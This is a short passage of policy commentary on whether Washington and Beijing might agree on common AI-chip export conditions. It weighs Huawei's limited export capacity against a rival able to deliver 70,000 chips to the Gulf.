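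If Bernstein is right, Washington has perhaps two years to propose common conditions before Huawei has many foreign customers to protect. Huawei would give up the least by accepting them now. But Beijing would gain little from agreeing, because it would be promising to limit exports that Huawei can hardly make, in return for fewer restrictions on a rival that can deliver 70,000 chips to the Gulf.
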